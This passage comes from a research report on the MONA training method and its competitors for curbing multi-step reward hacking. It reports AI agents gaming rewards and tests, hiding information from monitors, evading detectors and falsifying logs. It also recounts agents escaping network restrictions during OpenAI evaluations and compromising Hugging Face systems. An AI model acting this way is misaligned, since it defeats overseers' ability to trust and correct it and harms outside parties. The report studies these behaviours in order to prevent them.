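| Myopic approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with feedback the agent cannot change | 6% | 14.8 |

With Q-learning, the tampering rate was 26% for myopic approval and 12% for decoupled approval. The agents with myopic approval moved a block if they came across it while collecting apples, but they did not set up opportunities to tamper. This is how an agent trained with MONA should behave if a single step is enough to tamper. The agent trained against the detector learned to avoid detection by moving both blocks a little at a time.

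The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the overseer was unusually well informed. The team averaged only two training runs per method and warned that a short horizon may help more or less in other tasks. Farquhar and colleagues consider decoupled approval similar in aim to MONA but based on stronger assumptions. A developer could probably combine the two by having the agent write two sets of tests and use one, then training it on the approval given to the other.

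### Where the idea came from

MONA's technique predates its use for safety. In 2008, Knox and Stone's TAMER method trained agents on people's ratings of their actions. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues explain that such ratings already reflect an action's overall consequences, so the agent can simply choose the action with the highest expected rating. Farquhar and colleagues also cite a 2012 paper in which Knox and Stone studied how much an agent should discount future human rewards. They say it showed that agents can optimize human feedback myopically, but it did not focus on reward hacking.

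In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed the *approval-directed agent* as a safer design for AI. It takes the action that its overseer would rate highest after thinking at length. The agent does not pursue a goal of its own, so Christiano expected errors in its design to do less damage. A careless overseer would get a mediocre agent instead of one working hard toward the wrong goal. Decoupled approval turned this proposal into algorithms that researchers could test.

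By 2022, researchers were also discussing such ideas under the name "process supervision", but they used the term in different ways. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) explained in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* why their organization, Ought, builds systems that divide a task into parts people can understand, with supervision of each reasoning step. They wanted to use machine learning for tasks such as long-range forecasting, where outcomes are not available for training.

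Steven Byrnes described a version much closer to MONA in the 2023 post *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, whose title did not include “MONA” until 2025. Byrnes had learned of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, who credited it mainly to Christiano. In this version, the AI thinks in isolation for a limited time and then proposes an action in the real world. People stop a small share of the proposals and judge them without carrying them out. Each judgment changes only how the AI thinks between one proposal and the next.

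Under this proposal, the AI may think for hours in ways that nobody understands, as long as it cannot act on the outside world while it thinks. Byrnes agreed that the proposal would avoid gradually reinforcing hidden attempts to gain power, but expected it to make advanced AI much less capable. MONA does not require this isolation, and it can add a reward from the environment.

When the MONA paper appeared, Byrnes asked in the comments on the blog post whether it described the same idea. Rohin Shah said it did, and traced the idea to Christiano, partly through Jonathan Uesato, a lead author of both the decoupled-approval paper and the 2022 mathematics paper. Shah said the team aimed to state the idea more rigorously, explain where its safety benefits come from and how it differs from other kinds of process supervision, and test it.

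The 2025 paper's clearest addition was the comparison under identical rewards. In the earlier apple-collecting experiment, the ordinary RL agents learned from rewards and the others from approval, so the results could not separate the effect of the short horizon from that of better feedback. Farquhar and colleagues also proved which incentives the short horizon removes, and showed how approval based on outcomes can bring a hack back. As far as they know, their loan task was the first demonstration that a standard reinforcement learning setup can teach a language-model agent to hide information in its text.

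## Choosing the step size, the horizon and whether to use the method

A developer who wants to train an agent with MONA has to decide how much of the agent's work counts as one step. The developer can also relax the method by optimizing a few steps together, or conclude that its drawbacks are too great for the task.

### How large a step should be

Many environments have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a web server, but that step may be too large. Farquhar and colleagues set two limits. A step should be no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, because MONA does not prevent a hack that fits inside one step. It should also be safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm.

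Their paper imagines an agent that learns to make a profit by operating a computer. It unexpectedly discovers that it can create email accounts and send people ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Suppose that one job takes this agent 10,000 clicks. The developer could divide the job in several ways:

| Size of a step | Ratings per job | What the overseer rates | What fits inside one step |
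|---|---|---|---|
| One click | 10,000 | A click on one screen | Sending an email that is already written |
| 100 clicks | 100 | A short piece of work, such as a set of emails | Writing and sending a batch of ransomware emails |
| The whole job | 1 | The profit and a very long log | The entire scheme |

If each step is a single click, the overseer can see what the click does but often can't tell what it is for. Opening an email account could be the start of a newsletter or of a ransomware campaign. A useful click may also look barely better than a useless one, so random variation in the ratings can hide the difference.

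A step of 100 clicks gives the overseer something more meaningful to rate. Rohin Shah suggested steps of about this size in the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post. The overseer then has to recognize a ransomware email, since the agent could write and send one within a single step. But if the agent opened the accounts and collected the addresses in earlier steps, the ransom money would not count toward the reward for those steps.

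If the whole job is one step, there are no later rewards to cut off, so training on the profit is the same as ordinary RL.

Strictly speaking, 100 clicks are a single step only if the agent chooses them all in advance. If it sees the screen after each click and reacts, they are 100 steps that share one score, like the rounds of bidding in a single auction in the auction task. The agent can then learn hacks that span many clicks, and the overseer has to judge the sequence as a whole.

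If a single click can do unacceptable damage, no step is small enough to be safe, and the developer has to restrict what the agent can do. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of preventing a computer-using agent from fully deleting a file, but warn that in the real world there are usually many ways to do the same thing, so it is hard to block them all. A developer could also end a step early whenever the agent is about to send, pay for or delete something, so that the overseer rates that action by itself. This suggestion is an inference from the rule, and no published experiment has tested it.

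The right step size also depends on the agent. A weak agent may be unable to do much harm in 100 clicks, but a much more capable one could. The paper warns that the safe step for strongly superhuman agents may be very short, and nobody knows how short. A step size that was safe for one model may therefore be too large for its successor.

### Optimizing a few steps together

The developer can also keep the steps small and let a few later rewards count. In *M-step myopia*, training scores each step on the rewards of M consecutive steps, starting with the current one, and approval stands in for everything after them. For step i, the score is:

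rᴵ(i) + γ · rᴵ(i + 1) + … + γ^(M − 1) · rᴵ(i + M − 1) + rᴬ(i + M − 1)

This is MONA's objective when M = 1. When M covers the rest of the episode, the approval has nothing left to predict, so the objective is the same as in ordinary RL.

The paper counts M in two ways. In its tabular algorithm and its discussion of the results, MONA has M = 1, as in this report. But its general formula adds M + 1 rewards and takes the approval from the step after the last of them. With M = 1, that formula adds two rewards, and with M = 0, it combines the current step's reward with the next step's approval. Neither is MONA, so the formula above changes both the number of rewards and the step the approval comes from, to match the rest of the paper.

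The sources also differ on how often to add the approval. The general formula adds it once, at the end. The description of the tabular algorithm adds approval to the reward, which would include it at every step, and Heath's formula also sums it over every step in the window. The difference doesn't matter in MONA itself, where the window is one step long, but it can matter a lot for longer windows.

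Suppose that the agent in Camera Dropbox is about to push the first box into the hole. The approval of a move is what an honest policy could still earn from the resulting position. With M = 2, the agent compares pushing now with stepping aside and coming back:

| Choice | Approval added once, at the end | Approval added at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box and end the episode | 0.99 | 0.99 |
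| Step aside, then return | −0.02 + 0.99 = 0.97 | (−0.01 + 0.98) + (−0.01 + 0.99) = 1.95 |

If the agent collects approval at every step, it does better by waiting. It faces the same choice after each return, so it would never push the box, like the bicycle-riding agent that went in circles. In the paper's experiments, long horizons led to hacking instead of waiting, which suggests that the program did not add up approvals this way.

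The problem disappears if approval measures how much a move improves the position. The improvements over several moves then add up to the value of the last position minus the value of the first. Since every option starts from the same position, the agent makes the same choice as it would if approval came only once, at the end.

### Why not simply discount later rewards

A discount factor below 1 also makes an agent more short-sighted, but in a different way. With γ = 0.8, the influence of later rewards fades gradually. With M = 5 and no discounting, rewards inside the window count in full and the rest do not count at all:

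| Delay before the reward | Weight with γ = 0.8 | Weight with M = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.80 | 1 |
| 4 steps | 0.41 | 1 |
| 5 steps | 0.33 | 0 |
| 20 steps | 0.01 | 0 |

A large enough reward can outweigh a discount. If a hack earns 100 after 20 steps, its first step still gets about 1.2 in credit after discounting, which may be more than any honest action earns there. The fixed window gives that step no credit, and it also preserves more of the near-term planning that makes an agent useful.

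However, rewards beyond the window can still have an indirect influence when M is greater than 1. Farquhar and colleagues explain that these rewards shape the agent's actions at later steps, which affect the rewards inside the window.

In an invented example with M = 2, the agent can prepare a hack at step 2 that gives a reward of 1 at step 3. Preparing it lowers the reward at step 2 by 0.5, or by only 0.1 if the agent laid the groundwork at step 1. The action at step 2 is trained on the rewards from steps 2 and 3, so the agent learns to prepare the hack in either case. Because it will prepare the hack anyway, laying the groundwork raises the reward at step 2 by 0.4, and this gain counts toward step 1. The agent therefore learns a three-step hack, although the reward at step 3 never counts toward step 1. With M = 1, preparing the hack only lowers the reward that step 2 is trained on, so the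 agent doesn't learn to do it and has no use for the groundwork.

According to the paper, this indirect influence is likely to be hard to predict but probably more benign than optimizing the later rewards directly. The paper's tabular experiments would not reveal the problem in the example, because their agent plans at step 1 as if its next action will maximize only the reward remaining in the current window. It therefore doesn't expect to prepare the hack.

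With a sliding window of 100 clicks, each click is trained on rewards up to its own end point, so a chain of preparations can reach further than 100 clicks. Fixed blocks would avoid this problem. If a developer divides a job into blocks of 100 clicks, each click is trained only on rewards up to the end of its block, so the agent does not learn to use one block to prepare for the next. Lengthening the step therefore seems safer than lengthening a sliding horizon to the same number of clicks, provided that the overseer can judge the whole block.

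### How long a horizon is safe

A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more room for multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues varied Camera Dropbox to see how wide a range of horizons is long enough for the task but too short for the hack.

Both the honest solution and the hack take more steps on larger grids because the agent has to walk and push boxes further, so it needed a longer horizon to learn either one. The overall pattern stayed the same at each level of noise in the approval.

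In other runs, the team made only the hack harder. They replaced the two solid boxes with four semi-translucent ones and varied how many the agent needed to block the camera, from one to three. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned to hack. With four boxes, the agent could also hack more severely by pushing more than two into the hole, which the team tracked separately.

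Together, these runs suggest that the safe horizon depends on how much further ahead an agent has to look to find the hack than to do the task well, not on the length of the task. A developer may know roughly how long the honest solution takes, but can't estimate this for a hack that nobody has thought of. The easiest hack sets the limit, even if most hacks are much harder. The paper therefore recommends a conservative estimate.

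Trying out different horizons is not a reliable substitute, because performance does not always rise or fall steadily with M. The three-step problem described earlier, in which one path earns 91 and the other −91, shows this:

| Horizon | Score of the good path | Score of the bad path | Return the agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | 1 | −1 | 91 |
| M = 2 | 1 − 10 = −9 | −1 + 10 = 9 | −91 |
| M = 3 | 1 − 10 + 100 = 91 | −1 + 10 − 100 = −91 | 91 |

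A developer who tried only M = 1 and M = 2 would conclude that looking further ahead is harmful, and one who tried only M = 2 and M = 3 would conclude the opposite. Only the full horizon guarantees the highest return, and that guarantee covers the observed reward, which may include hacks. (The example also supports the count used here. If M = 1 included two rewards, as in the paper's general formula, the "single-step" agent would take the bad path.)

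### What the method costs in performance

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less observed reward than one trained with ordinary RL, because MONA does not maximize the return. Some of this loss is harmless, such as losing the extra reward that came from trivial tests in the coding task. But the agent also performs worse at the intended task when the overseer fails to see the value of a good step.

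AlphaGo's move 37 shows how this happens. Top players rating each move for MONA would probably have given it low approval, because it looked like a blunder. The eventual win would not have offset that low approval, because MONA doesn't count rewards from later moves. In theory, an overseer who knew the exact value of every position would have approved of the move, so the short horizon alone does not rule it out. The limit is the overseer's understanding. The agent's explanations or a stronger predictor could extend it, but with the risks described earlier.

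MONA also has little to offer in Go, because the rules define winning perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most valuable when the final reward is imperfect and people do not trust their ability to judge the steps that led to it.

Whether MONA is worth using depends on the stakes. Suppose MONA lowers the value of an agent's work by c, and ordinary RL has a probability p of teaching a multi-step hack that does damage L before anyone notices. If MONA reliably prevented the hack, it would be worth using when p · L is greater than c. With c = 5 and p = 1%, the damage would have to exceed 500. An agent that sorts photographs is unlikely to cause that much damage, but an agent that manages a power grid might.

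Nobody has measured these quantities for current agents. The nearest evidence on c comes from methods that resemble MONA but differ in other ways. The loss was about three percentage points in Uesato, Kushman and colleagues' mathematics experiments and about 15 in Wei and colleagues' search task. A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post raised the concern that even a benign superhuman agent would routinely do things people have never seen. If so, limiting an agent to what its overseer understands would sacrifice more performance as the agent became more capable.

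### The advice from 2025

The MONA team did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 because those agents were too weak and people used them for tasks with too little at stake. Shah wrote in the comments that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, and even less of the multi-step kind. Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring and detection first. They thought MONA might become necessary, though not sufficient, once important hacks could escape detection or agents could prevent people from patching them. They mentioned the ability to self-replicate as a particular warning sign.

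They also described an exception in which a developer may need MONA earlier. This applies when a safety property is so important that even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable, and the monitor may miss some of them. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

Suppose the developer scans all of the ransomware agent's outgoing code and penalizes anything malicious. Ordinary RL may then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner doesn't recognize it. According to the paper, MONA would not teach this trick even if the overseer had never considered it, because compressed code would look no more useful to them.

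This argument holds if the agent compresses the code in one step and the scanner's penalty comes in a later one. If the agent compresses and sends the code in the same step, avoiding the penalty raises that step's score, so MONA rewards the compression too. Step size therefore matters even when the monitor is the main concern.

In the paper's conclusion, the team went further and advised against full-horizon training for any system with a monitor-like reward, unless the developer can tolerate hidden reasoning. They gave this warning because ordinary RL had taught the loan agents to hide nationality from a monitor, and it already applied to the systems of 2025.

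### How the advice stands in 2026

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the misuse of OpenAI's internal software system show that the claim of little serious reward hacking no longer holds for frontier agents.

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) describes a more damaging case from July 2026. Agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to exploit particular vulnerabilities and submit the answers they found. Many already had the answers by unauthorized means but expected a check on how they had obtained them, although OpenAI's grader performed no such check. They attacked further systems to find ways around the check they expected, and some developed ways to falsify a record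 of their commands.

MONA targets this kind of behavior, because tampering with a record helps an agent only when someone reads the record later. But the agents did this during an evaluation, and the account does not establish which training rewards, if any, encouraged it, so it does not show that MONA would have prevented the attack.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that such incidents result from training that focuses on reward. Baum analyzes an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still increases the agent's average reward, training can teach it to treat the rule as an obstacle. In an invented example, a violation gains the agent 0.4 in reward, and the penalty for being caught is 2. A monitor that catches 30% of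 violations imposes an average penalty of 0.6, enough to deter the agent. If the agent learns to hide violations so well that the monitor catches only 10%, the average penalty falls to 0.2, which is less than the gain.

Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe, and that better monitors help but lead to a high-stakes contest between monitors and agents trying to evade them. This supports the exception that Farquhar and colleagues made for weak monitors. MONA would address part of the problem. If the agent switches off a log at step 3 and breaks the rule at step 20, the smaller penalty at step 20 does not reward switching off the log. But if it hides the violation and commits it in the same step, its incentive is the same as in ordinary RL.

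Gans and Holden are more optimistic about monitoring. In their economic model, even rare audits deter every type of agent, as long as the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent cannot learn in advance what the auditors will check. Under stronger audits, the violations that remain are also better hidden. If agents can erase the evidence, developers have to make violations less profitable or concealment harder. MONA could help make violations less profitable, because an agent that erased a log at one step would get no credit for the reward at a later step.

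Other evidence favors simpler measures. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of its "own ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined the phrase to mean the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five attempts. Five runs are few, but a developer should try better instructions before accepting MONA's drawbacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's low hacking rate in Gray Swan's comparison also suggests that developers can greatly reduce the hacking that outsiders can detect, apparently without MONA.

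Reward hacking may do harm even when the task is unimportant. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues from 2025, which found that models that learned to hack in coding environments went on to misbehave more broadly, including by sabotage. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider most past reward hacking benign and usually fixable by changing the objective, but they argue that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. This fits the MONA team's view that the method will matter more as agents improve, but it doesn't show when developers should switch to it.

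### Remedies that compete with MONA

Developers in 2026 also have newer alternatives, such as GRAFT, which addresses the same weakness of monitors that Baum describes. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle. The model returned a solution and a function to test it, and earned the full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, or by removing the check that it had used each number only once.

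The monitor detected only the first trick. When the team penalized the attempts the monitor flagged, the model stopped using that trick but used the second in about 26% of its attempts, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking.

GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged but changes which parts of the network learn from it. It adds two groups of neurons to the model. Attempts that the monitor flags update only one group, and all other attempts update both. After training, the developer removes the group that learned from the flagged attempts. The model also trains on separate tasks that it cannot hack, with that group switched off.

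With GRAFT, all kinds of hacking fell to nearly zero. In a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. In a control run without the monitor's sorting, the model still cheated in about 22% of its attempts after the same removal.

MONA would have made no difference here, because the model wrote the solution and the test in one response with one reward. GRAFT can reduce hacks within a single step, which MONA cannot do. But GRAFT needs a monitor that catches at least some of the hacking, while MONA can work even if nobody can detect any. The two methods could probably be combined, since GRAFT controls which neurons an update changes and MONA controls which rewards enter the update.

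Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested GRAFT only with small models and simple monitors, as they acknowledge in their summary of the work, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. Most of their reinforcement learning used single responses. For coding over several turns, they trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded attempts, so it remains unclear how well GRAFT handles long-horizon reinforcement learning.

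Another approach is to monitor a model's internal states, as Qu (2026) does with a coding model in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. The monitor was prepared on an early version of the model, without examples of that model's own hacks. It detected hacking in a later version, after reinforcement learning had made hacking more common. Using the monitor to guide training reduced hacking and increased the rate of honest solutions. It could warn developers earlier than reading the model's output would, but by the antibiotic argument, longer training against the monitor may teach a model to evade it, which is worth checking.

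### What developers do now

As of early December 2026, no laboratory, including Google DeepMind, appears to have publicly reported using MONA to train a released model. This is weak evidence about private use, because companies rarely publish the details of their reinforcement learning.

The reports that do discuss reward hacking describe patching and detection. The *Avalon-M1* team merged 305 fixes into 114 collections of training environments during one run. Some environments had leaked the names of hidden tests, and others had left the correct solution in the code history. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading each solution in a separate environment so that the agent could not tamper with the grader. A judge model then checked the passing solutions for hacks, and the solutions it flagged earned no reward.

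These measures remove many opportunities to cheat, and a developer would need most of them under MONA too, since a model can exploit a leaked solution in a single step. But giving detected hacks zero reward trains the model against a monitor. Ward and colleagues' puzzle shows how a model can respond by switching to a hack the monitor misses.

For most current training, the 2025 advice to start with better environments and monitoring still seems reasonable. The exceptions to that advice now cover more cases, because agents work on longer tasks and developers routinely use judge models as part of the reward. The case for MONA is strongest when one step produces text for a monitor to check and a later step earns a reward for using that text, as in the loan task.

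A developer could apply the method to just that part of the task. Later reward would not count toward the monitored text, and ordinary RL could continue elsewhere. As in the Qwen loan study, the developer would first have to split any response that contains both monitored text and other output. This would limit the loss of performance to the part of the task where hidden reasoning is the greatest concern, but nobody appears to have tested it.
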